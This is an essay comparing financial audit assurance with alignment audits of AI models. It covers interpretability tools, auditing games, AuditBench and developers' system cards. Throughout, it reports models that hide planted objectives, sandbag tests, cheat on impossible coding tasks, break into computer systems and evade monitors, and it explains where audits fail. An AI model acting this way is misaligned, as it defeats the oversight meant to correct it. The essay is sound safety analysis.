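*NMC Health v EY* (Bubb Humfryes, 2026), a commentary from the law firm DAC Beachcroft, takes the small settlement as a sign that EY's arguments had serious merit. That is plausible, but some of those arguments concerned causation and shared fault, so the amount is weak evidence about the quality of the audits. The commentary also argues that the banks that lent to NMC were better placed to investigate it than EY was. Perhaps they were, but lenders ask for audited accounts partly so that they don't each have to repeat the auditor's work.

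### How much a written limit helps

The standard warning about forgery and collusion helps auditors mainly by making clear that a missed fraud does not prove negligence. The claimant has to identify something that a competent auditor would have done and this one did not. The warning therefore helps most when the auditor's files show that every reasonable check found nothing wrong. It did not protect PwC, and Crowe conceded breaches that it could hardly have blamed on the limits of auditing. Crowe avoided paying most of the money mainly because causation was difficult to prove, and secondarily because of the directors' guilt.

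In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 voids any term that exempts an auditor from liability to the company for a negligent audit, although shareholders can approve a cap on that liability if it is fair and reasonable.

British audit reports contain a different sentence with more legal force, in which the auditor accepts responsibility only to the company and its shareholders as a body. Auditors adopted it after a Scottish judge in 2002 allowed the Royal Bank of Scotland to pursue a claim against a borrower's auditors, Bannerman Johnstone Maclay, partly because they had not disclaimed responsibility to the bank. In 2015 an English judge threw out a similar claim by Barclays against Grant Thornton because its reports contained such a disclaimer. It is therefore much easier for auditors to limit who may rely on the report than to limit how carefully they must do the audit.

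Most of the loss stays with other people. The figures below measure somewhat different things, since NMC's is the amount claimed and the others are money lost:

| Failed company | Loss or claim | Auditor's payment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Bank | $2.96 billion (FDIC's estimated loss) | $335 million | 11% |
| Wine Enterprise | £4.2 million (shareholders' investment) | £102,000 plus interest | 2% |
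| NMC Health | £1.94 billion (claim before interest) | £105.5 million | 5% |

Claimants do not keep all the money they recover. NMC's administrators repaid £47.9 million to the investors who had funded the lawsuit and gave them a return of £22.2 million, which left about a third of the settlement before other costs. The administrators expect shareholders to receive nothing. The wine company's legal costs far exceed its award. At Colonial, the deposit insurance fund, which American banks pay for, bore the rest of the FDIC's loss.

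Small payments by auditors may also increase fraud. In the inspection game, halving the auditor's loss from a missed fraud would double the fraud rate from 2 to 4 percent. Real auditors also face fines and lost clients, which would reduce the effect.

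## What interpretability-based alignment verdicts can miss

An alignment verdict based only on an AI system's behaviour could be wrong, even after thousands of tests, because a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a finite number of exchanges cannot identify such a system's goals, because systems with different goals could give the same answers. It concludes that evaluators also need some access to the system's internals.

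Evaluating an AI system only by questioning it is like auditing a company only by interviewing its managers. Examining the system's internals is closer to examining the company's ledger, but unlike a ledger, those internals weren't designed for people to read.

### What the investigator examines

A language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. Its developer uses training to set its weights, which are billions of numbers. When the model processes a text, it combines the weights with the text to compute long lists of numbers called activations. An investigator with full access can copy all of these numbers, but nobody can see a goal by looking at a list of 5,000 activations. Investigators therefore use tools to translate the numbers into something they can interpret.

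A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build one for deception, they can tell the model to play an honest or a dishonest character, record its activations in both cases, and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. If the probe later gives a high score to an ordinary answer, the model may be representing something like dishonesty.

A sparse autoencoder splits each activation into a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might be active on text about government regulation and another on text about baking. An AI system usually writes the feature labels, so the investigator also depends on their accuracy.

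Investigators can also run the same text through versions of a model from before and after some training, subtract one set of activations from the other, and translate the difference into words. Another tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens shows which words the model would produce if its computation stopped partway.

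Finally, a person or an AI agent reads the results, guesses what the model is doing, tests the guess by questioning the model, and writes the conclusion.

| Step | What has to be true | How it can fail with nobody at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The dishonesty in the training examples looks the same inside the model as the dishonesty that matters | The probe reacts to play-acting or odd phrasing |
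| Sparse autoencoder | The dictionary contains the important feature, with the right label | The feature is missing or the label is wrong |
| Comparison of versions | The earlier version lacks the behaviour | Both versions have it, so it disappears in the subtraction |
| Investigator's conclusion | The investigator thinks of the right explanation | The evidence is there, but the investigator misreads it |

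The usual quality check for a sparse autoencoder is whether its features add up to something close to the original activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested this check on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although they reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data. On real activations, the researchers then compared normal autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for feature interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones.

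If a hidden goal corresponded to one true feature, and the autoencoder was equally likely to recover any true feature, a recovery rate of 7 to 9 percent would give the investigator less than a one in ten chance of seeing it. Recovery may be easier or harder in real models than in the artificial data, and nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against. An investigator who finds no suspicious feature therefore cannot tell whether the model has none or the autoencoder missed one.

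Comparing a model with reference models can work very well when the references are right. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three objectives in each of two models: promoting a fictional dessert brand, arguing that the planets move in epicycles as Ptolemy thought, and slipping in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Comparison with a set of reference models found features whose most typical examples explicitly mentioned the objective. These features were on average 5 to 22 times as active on the relevant text as on ordinary text. But the researchers had ensured that no reference model shared the objectives. If a bad tendency came from data that every developer uses, the reference models would probably have it too, and the comparison would miss it.

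### Two blind auditing games

Researchers usually test these methods with planted behaviours, which are hidden tendencies they train into a model so that they know the right answer. In an auditing game, one group plants the behaviour and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it. The objective was reward-model sycophancy, which means giving answers that get high scores from the program that rates a model during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

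The teams' methods included sparse autoencoders. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the successful teams with identifying the objective by inspecting active features. But the game also introduced techniques that need no access to activations, such as getting the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. So the three teams' success does not show how much the internal tools added.

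Three successes in four attempts is also a very small sample. If every team had the same chance of success, the 95 percent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 19 to 99 percent. All four teams examined the same model, so the game is even weaker evidence about other hidden objectives. It had no harmless decoys built to attract suspicion, so it could not measure how often investigators accuse a well-behaved model.

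A later game, run by the British government's AI Security Institute with the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic, did include decoys. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities. Developers test new models for dangerous skills, such as hacking, and a model that deliberately did badly would seem safer than it is. One group prepared five models, of which two underperformed on some tests and three were harmless, and the investigators had to say which were which.

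After 160 hours, the investigators had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as underperforming. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance.

The investigators relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts, so the internal tools were not the main cause of the failure. Their deception probes gave clearly higher scores to one of the underperforming models across many tests, but the investigators did not trust them enough to act on this. They had some reason to be wary, because harmless verbal habits in other models also set off the probes. One harmless model looked suspicious only because the investigators had compared its scores with too few ordinary conversations, and a larger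 set would have removed the difference.

The most instructive mistake involved a harmless model that was a copy of an ordinary, fairly weak one, with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators expected a more capable model, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. A financial auditor can similarly mistake an incompetent bookkeeper's errors for fraud.

One method, training a model on a single correct answer, did restore the full performance of both underperforming models. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing the problem than at identifying which models had it. In an easier trial game, the same investigators had detected one of the two underperforming models and had not wrongly flagged any others. The number of hidden behaviours an investigator finds therefore depends heavily on how hard the other side tried to hide them. Taylor and colleagues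 say they cannot offer quantitative guarantees, because they had only ten models across both games and one group of investigators.

### What AuditBench found

Human investigators are expensive, and they cannot repeat a test once they know the answer. AuditBench uses an AI agent instead, so researchers can repeat the test many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. The versions cover 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

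Each behaviour appears in four models. The researchers planted it with either transcripts of example conversations that show it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit to it, using a weaker or a stronger method.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target model and, in most versions of the test, use one extra tool. It then listed ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 896 investigations per configuration.

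With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of investigations. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58 percent without examining the target model's internals. They used a second AI system to generate many varied prompts for techniques such as writing the start of the target's reply. Without the second system, the same techniques were no better than chat.

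The five tools that use the model's internals helped on average only with the easiest group of models:

| How researchers planted and hid the behaviour | Average effect of adding an internal tool |
|---|---|
| Documents, weaker concealment training | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts, weaker concealment training | Almost no change, at about 34% |
| Documents, stronger concealment training | Success falls by 3.5 percentage points |
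| Transcripts, stronger concealment training | Success falls by 3.8 percentage points |

A tool that provides extra evidence can make an investigator less successful, because the investigator spends time on it. The clearest case was honesty steering, in which researchers change a model's activations to push it towards honest answers. Models often confessed to misconduct they had not committed. The investigator followed up these false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

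Some successes don't show up in the averages. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation that appeared only when a user brought up specific legislation. In the easiest version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 investigations using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator found it in 8, because active features about regulation and criticism of government helped in choosing what to ask. But activation oracles led to 14 successes, and two of the prompting tools led to 15 each.

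Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped to find this. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator guessed the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts. The internal tools probably failed because the behaviour depends on who is asking, and the activations they analysed came from 50 general prompts.

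Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an investigator concludes from it the "tool-to-agent gap". One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder surfaced features about the format of competitive programming problems, which were a useful clue, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tried an impossible problem. Similarly, in the examination of Peregrine, a supervisor received the true bank balance but did not compare it with the company's figure.

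The success rates would be different for a real verdict. The investigator gets ten guesses and needs only one to be right, which makes the task easier. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a clean model. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak investigator by late-2026 standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the evidence.

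### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) suspected that the usual way of planting a behaviour in a model makes it unnaturally visible. Researchers typically take a finished model and train it further on thousands of examples about one subject. If every example concerns baking, the model can do better in training by representing baking whatever the text is about, and this constant bias is easy to detect.

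To test this, the researchers examined 33 models with planted behaviours. They fed each model and its original version 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, averaged the differences in activations over the first few words, and translated the result into words. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, these included "culinary". For a model that had become fond of cats after training only on lists of numbers, they included "cat" and "kitty".

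An AI investigator that saw these differences identified the general aim of the training for 91 percent of the models. The best investigator using only chat did so for 39 percent, even though it could ask ten times as many questions. The researchers found little or no trace in models with broad training, the sort developers use to make chat assistants. A high success rate on narrowly trained models may therefore be weak evidence that the method can detect tendencies a model picks up in ordinary training.

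Minder and colleagues recommended diluting the training with unrelated text, which greatly weakened the traces it left in their models. Szablewski and colleagues found dilution less reliable. They trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and kept the strength of each quirk similar. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, dilution made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and made no difference in four.

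The broader result is that the training method strongly affects how easily a tool can reveal a quirk, even when the models behave almost identically. Activation oracles led to the right quirk in 41 percent of attempts on directly trained models, but only 16 percent on models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers. No training method was consistently easiest to audit. The strongest results generally needed a reference version of the model for comparison, and many leading models have no natural one. The models were very small by current standards, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the differences.

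Planting a behaviour in a model can also make an interpretability tool look worse than it is. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retested 80 published models that follow hidden rules when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had cut the models' chat quality score to 86 percent of the unmodified model's, and their score for natural-looking reasoning to 47 percent. Gentler retraining repaired much of this damage. The logit lens, one such tool, improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, which suggests the damage had obscured the hidden rule. The evidence is a correlation, but 19 models from Szablewski's set showed the same pattern.

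These studies compare one planted behaviour with another. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, a model called Gemma misread a short function that picks a random number, saying it returned values from 2 to 9 when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers instead of 26, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

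The researchers collected thousands of such cases with an automated pipeline. They then showed an AI system a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some versions of the system could also consult activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a tool that describes activations in plain language. None of these versions did better than the one that saw only the conversation. This held for both models in the main test and for three AI systems used as predictors.

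Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with planted behaviours to what stands out in a tool's output. If a model has a secret word, a tool may show that word when the conversation is unrelated to it. When the cause of a behaviour is already in the prompt, the tool shows the cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. An AI judge that checked the plain-language descriptions found the link stated outright for only 0.6 percent of the prompt changes that altered the behaviour.

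The tools might still be able to expose a hidden goal, since a goal that the model carries into every conversation might stand out as a planted secret does. The test also used only tools that read activations, and tools that trace how the weights produce an answer might do better. But the tools did not work here on behaviours that nobody planted, and anyone relying on an alignment verdict would want evidence that they do.

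### What finding 60 out of 60 would prove

Suppose a team plants 60 behaviours, one in each of 60 models, and investigators find all of them. It would be natural to conclude that the method misses almost nothing. To see how much the result really supports, let p be the true chance of missing a behaviour. If the cases are independent, the chance of finding all 60 is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 5 percent of the time:

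(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The investigators could therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that they miss fewer than about one in 20 behaviours of this kind. If their true miss rate were 2 percent, they would still have about a 30 percent chance of finding all 60.

| Planted cases, all found | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
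| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates the bound. If the investigators had missed one of the 60, the bound would rise to about 7.7 percent.

The calculation requires 60 independent cases, which are harder to arrange than 60 models. Suppose the team had planted 15 behaviours in four models each, much as AuditBench does with its 14. If a method that finds a behaviour in one model always finds it in the other three, the team has run only 15 independent tests, and the bound is about 18 percent. Repeating the investigation 16 times on each model would not lower the bound, because repetition measures the investigator's consistency without adding new behaviours.

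Investigators could also get a perfect score by accusing every model. A fair test must therefore include models with nothing planted in them, ideally some that look suspicious. If they cleared 60 such models without a mistake, they could put the same 4.9 percent bound on their rate of false accusations, but only for similar harmless models.

The bound also applies only to cases like those tested. An auditor who checks 76 randomly chosen invoices can draw a conclusion about the rest because each had the same chance of selection. Nobody can choose 60 real hidden goals at random, because nobody has a list of them. The 60 planted cases are more like forged invoices that the auditor's colleagues made for practice.

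Suppose half of the hidden goals in real models resemble the planted ones, and investigators miss 5 percent of these. The other half arise from ordinary training and leave no obvious trace, and investigators miss 90 percent of them. The overall miss rate would be 47.5 percent, and even a perfect score on planted cases would not reveal it. The 90 percent is invented, but the planted cases cannot rule it out. Testing 300 planted cases instead of 60 would make the 5 percent more precise but would not help estimate the 90 percent.

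### False evidence from the developer or from the model

Someone investigating an AI system can receive false evidence, just as a financial auditor can. The developer, the model, or both could be deceiving them, and deception by the developer requires a different remedy from deception by the model.

A dishonest developer could mislead an investigator, much as a dishonest manager misleads an auditor. It could provide a different version of the model from the one it sells, withhold the earlier version needed for a comparison, or train the model specifically to pass the tests. The audit rules apply fairly well here. The investigator could copy the weights from the computers that serve customers, just as an auditor gets a bank balance from the bank. If the developer has the training records but refuses to hand them over, the investigator has a reason to withhold a clean verdict.

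Alternatively, the developer may be honest and the model deceptive. The developer would then hand over everything, but might be as mistaken about the model as the investigator. Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, found that a deceptive model can lead both internal and behavioural audits to confident wrong answers. Getting evidence directly from the model does not solve this problem, because the model is the deceiver. A financial auditor can check a company's cash balance with its bank, but no independent party keeps a record of a model's goals.

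The planted behaviours in these studies are closer to deception by a developer, because people trained them in deliberately. Taylor and colleagues make this point about their own game, in which the models represent a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators and may be harder to catch than models that learn to underperform by accident. A model that reasons about its own strategy could be easier to catch if it leaves traces of that reasoning, or harder if it adapts to the investigation.

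Much of what went wrong in these studies involved no deception. Even if the developer is honest, an investigator can overlook a bad tendency because the feature dictionary is incomplete or nobody thinks to ask the right question, and too few baseline conversations can make a well-behaved model look suspicious. Investigators of AI systems cannot expect honest mistakes to be easier to find than fraud, as financial auditors can, because a goal that nobody planted and nobody is hiding may be harder to see than one that researchers planted for a test.

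## Whether alignment verdicts should state what they cannot catch

Most published verdicts on AI systems come from the companies that built them, usually in a system card, a long report on how the developer tested a new model. In accounting terms, a system card is closer to the managers' own accounts than to an audit opinion, although outside testers contribute to some of them. Developers already state some limits in these documents.

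### How developers word their verdicts

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 1 September 2026) put it at "low rather than very low". Anthropic had become less certain after its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It repeated the rating three weeks later in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026), and again in November for Mythos 5.2.

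These ratings combine the chance that a model has bad goals with the chance that it could do serious harm despite monitoring and security. The alignment verdict is one step in a longer argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and deals separately with misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

Anthropic supports the claim with its experience of earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. All four arguments are worded less strongly than the conclusion, and two of them make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is sound if they fail for different reasons. But if a model can recognise when it is being tested, several could fail together, like the three documents that all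 came from one finance director.

In the report's limitations section, Anthropic acknowledges that models may be better at acting covertly, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. It also acknowledges that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also considers its ways of measuring test recognition imperfect.

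Anthropic words some findings negatively, much as accountants do when they give limited assurance. Its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company "did not find any instances" of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. But Anthropic found the model unusually good at completing secret side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Readers need this second finding to judge how much weight to give the first.

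OpenAI was much less guarded when it launched its September 2026 model. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, claims only that Astra is better aligned than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

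That comparison calls for caution because, according to the same overview, Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Suppose each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor flagged 80 of the old model's cases but only 40 of Astra's. Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to try, so less revealing reasoning may not explain the drop in flags, but the number of flags alone cannot rule it out.

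The Astra system card is unusually plain about what OpenAI's methods cannot catch. According to Transformer, an AI publication, OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

Interpretability plays a small part in these assessments. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.1's internals takes up about four pages of a card of more than 200, in a part on the alignment assessment's reliability. For an earlier model, Mythos 5, Anthropic used interpretability to study behaviour it already knew about, and concluded that the model was aware some of its reckless actions were transgressive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists interpretability as one of four kinds of evidence, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. In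 its overview, OpenAI relies on behavioural tests and monitoring, and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

Developers may soon have to rely more on interpretability. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

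### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal for stating limits comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January paper on outside audits of leading AI companies. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with a list of what auditors at that level would still miss:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors cannot detect | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
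|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months testing one system from outside, with some internal documents | Abilities that take sophisticated prompting to reveal; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems or training; any intentional concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to internals, staff interviews and extensive documents | Problems in systems they did not sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
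| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception involving tampered monitoring or collusion; compromised hardware supply chains | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

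Brundage and colleagues based their dates for the top two levels on the assumption that companies and funders would soon invest heavily. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

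AAL-1 corresponds fairly closely to limited assurance in accounting. The auditor relies heavily on what the company says and reports finding no glaring problems. AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A financial auditor cannot assume this and has to treat management override as a risk at every company. At AAL-3, auditors could catch most concealment but not the most sophisticated collusion, which is close to what the IAASB says about a properly performed audit. None of the levels is called reasonable assurance, but on this comparison, reasonable assurance against a dishonest developer starts at about AAL-3, which did not yet exist in January 2026.

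The levels also differ in how much of a company they cover. A financial auditor gives an opinion on the whole company, but an AAL-1 auditor examines one AI system. Brundage and colleagues warn that such an audit can be right about the public product while missing a riskier model that staff use internally. Outside testers also do not always see the version that customers get. The blogger Zvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

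A harder problem is that the lists mostly cover deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues mention, under AAL-3, that alignment techniques across the whole industry could still have unknown weaknesses. But a model can also deceive an honest developer, so an alignment verdict's statement of limits has to cover concealment by the model.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report was narrower than an AAL-1 audit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say at the start that they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. Readers can therefore tell that METR checked Anthropic's reasoning and did not examine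 the models for this review. No financial auditor could accept a client's veto over the opinion, but METR at least disclosed this one and expects different terms in future.

### Why a verdict should come with limits

People who read only the launch page will read that Astra is the most aligned model in the world and will probably never see OpenAI's warning about covert sandbagging. A well-informed reader of the system card would form a much more cautious view. In surveys, many investors wanted absolute assurance against fraud, which suggests that readers of AI verdicts may also want more certainty than anyone can give them.

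The limits are also unusually large. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, though he still considers it a useful layer of defence among several. If he is right, readers of a verdict that rests on interpretability need to be told about this limit.

Stating what an investigation covered can also help outsiders notice what it left out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the platforms on which contractors rate the models' answers. The filters against biological weapons were off there. Anthropic has since raised the February rating to low, and thinks similar unknown problems are more likely than it had believed. If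 the February report had listed every platform that Anthropic checked, someone outside the company might have asked about the missing ones.

A company that leaves an important risk out of its filing for a planned public share sale can face lawsuits from investors, so it has a reason to be frank about limits. Anthropic made such a filing with the SEC in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company warned there that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models and may fail to detect subtle misaligned behaviour. People who use the model, or could be harmed by it, deserve at least as clear a warning as people who buy the shares.

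### Why a disclaimer may do little good

Warnings about AI models can become as generic as the standard paragraphs in audit reports. Anthropic's four limitations are candid, but another developer could use the same headings unchanged. OpenAI's sentence about sandbagging is more useful because it follows from tests of a particular model. Even that sentence could become generic if OpenAI repeated it in every system card, whatever the tests found.

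Requiring developers to write better warnings may not change how they treat the risks. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches. His reports contained frank warnings, and OpenAI released the models anyway. He resigned in 2026 because he thought AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi quotes him as arguing that people need to look deeper than specific rules and talk about culture.

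A disclaimer can also shield a developer whose model does something harmful that the developer warned it might not catch. This is less of a problem if courts treat the disclaimer as they treat auditors' warnings, which did not protect PwC once a judge found its work negligent. But proving negligence requires showing what careful work would have looked like, and interpretability has no settled standard for that.

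The most serious objection is that a warning would not help many of the people who bear the loss. A shareholder who knows that auditors miss some frauds can spread their money across 100 companies. If each has a 1 percent chance of collapsing because of a hidden fraud, the shareholder should expect to lose about 1 percent. If all 100 companies instead run on one AI model with a 1 percent chance of having a hidden harmful goal, the average loss could be the same, but there is a 1 percent chance of losing all 100 at once. Many of the people this would hurt never chose to rely on the verdict, so they could not act on a warning.

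Where one miss could be catastrophic, the developer therefore has to act on the limit as well as state it, for instance by restricting what the model can do or delaying its release. Anthropic partly follows this logic in its risk report, where it also considers what would happen if the alignment verdict were wrong. It concludes that its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from a pervasive hidden misalignment. Whether the overall risk is acceptable depends on what these words mean. A reader who takes "very unlikely" as 5 percent and "somewhat likely" as 60 percent gets a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, while one who takes them as 1 percent and 75 percent gets 0.25 percent.

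These objections are good reasons not to treat a disclaimer as a safeguard, but they don't support leaving it out. If a developer doesn't disclose its blind spots, it is harder for others to insist on restrictions that would make up for them.

### Whether anyone can claim reasonable assurance

In finance, "reasonable assurance" depends on a set of procedures that auditors, inspectors and judges can all look up. The warning that a properly performed audit may miss fraud is meaningful only because they know what "properly performed" requires. The phrase would be tempting for an AI company even without such procedures, because readers already know it and it sounds modest.

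Investigators of AI systems have no comparable rules on how many ordinary conversations to compare with suspicious ones, which tools to use, or when they may stop looking. Brundage and colleagues say standards for outside assessments of AI are still at an early stage, and propose an accreditation programme and an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB. Zvi complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides its risk ratings on "vibes", though he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. Financial auditors also rely on judgement, but an inspector can check whether they did the required tests first.

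Knowing the miss rate cannot be a strict requirement for an alignment verdict, since financial auditors issue opinions without knowing theirs. AI investigators can plant behaviours in a model and measure how many they miss, which auditors cannot do with frauds in real companies. But the result applies only to behaviours similar to the planted ones, and only to the places where the investigators look.

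Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows why the second condition matters. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The automated search had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic noticed this set only while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further incidents as serious as those four. If Anthropic had planted 60 fake incidents in the original 141,000 transcripts and the first scan had found every one, that perfect score would not have revealed the missing set.

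The comparison with auditing is weakest on liability. A financial auditor who signs a careless opinion can face a lawsuit, a fine or a ban, even if the sums recovered are often small. A developer that grades its own model has no independent signatory, and an outside reviewer whose work the developer can veto is not much closer to an auditor's position.

For now, nobody can honestly claim reasonable assurance that a leading AI model has no hidden goals. A claim of limited assurance is more defensible, provided that investigators describe their work in enough detail for readers to judge how much weight to give a failure to find any.

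### What the rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not require an audit or name a level of assurance. However, it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This gives developers some reason to state limits, since a safety claim is easier to attack as misleading when it omits its conditions.

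The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring stated limits. Developers who sign it must explain why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The code also calls for independent outside evaluations, with exceptions, but it does not set levels for the assurance that evaluators give.

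Six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, promising to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Unless the companies and their auditors also agree on a level of assurance, an audit could mean anything from a few weeks of outside testing to years of full access.

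Legislators can set a required level of assurance before audit methods are perfect. EU law already requires limited assurance for large companies' sustainability reports, a lower level than it requires for their accounts. A law on AI audits could also require limited assurance, and require auditors to list what they could not have detected.

### A specimen statement

Suppose an outside team spent ten weeks in early 2027 examining an imaginary model called Model K, with full access to its internals. Its statement might read like this:

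| Part | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The auditors found no sign that Model K pursues goals its developer did not intend. Their methods missed 9 of 60 planted goals and may miss most goals that arise in ordinary training. |
| Version examined | Model K 4.2, copied on 3 March 2027 from the servers that answer customers. The auditors did not examine the developer's internal research models. |
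| Access | Ten weeks with the model's weights, its activations and a version from before the final stage of training. The developer let the auditors search its training data but not copy it. It could correct factual errors in this statement but could not veto it. |
| Methods | Probes, sparse autoencoders, comparison of the two versions, and automated questioning. Two people checked every conclusion that an AI agent reached. |
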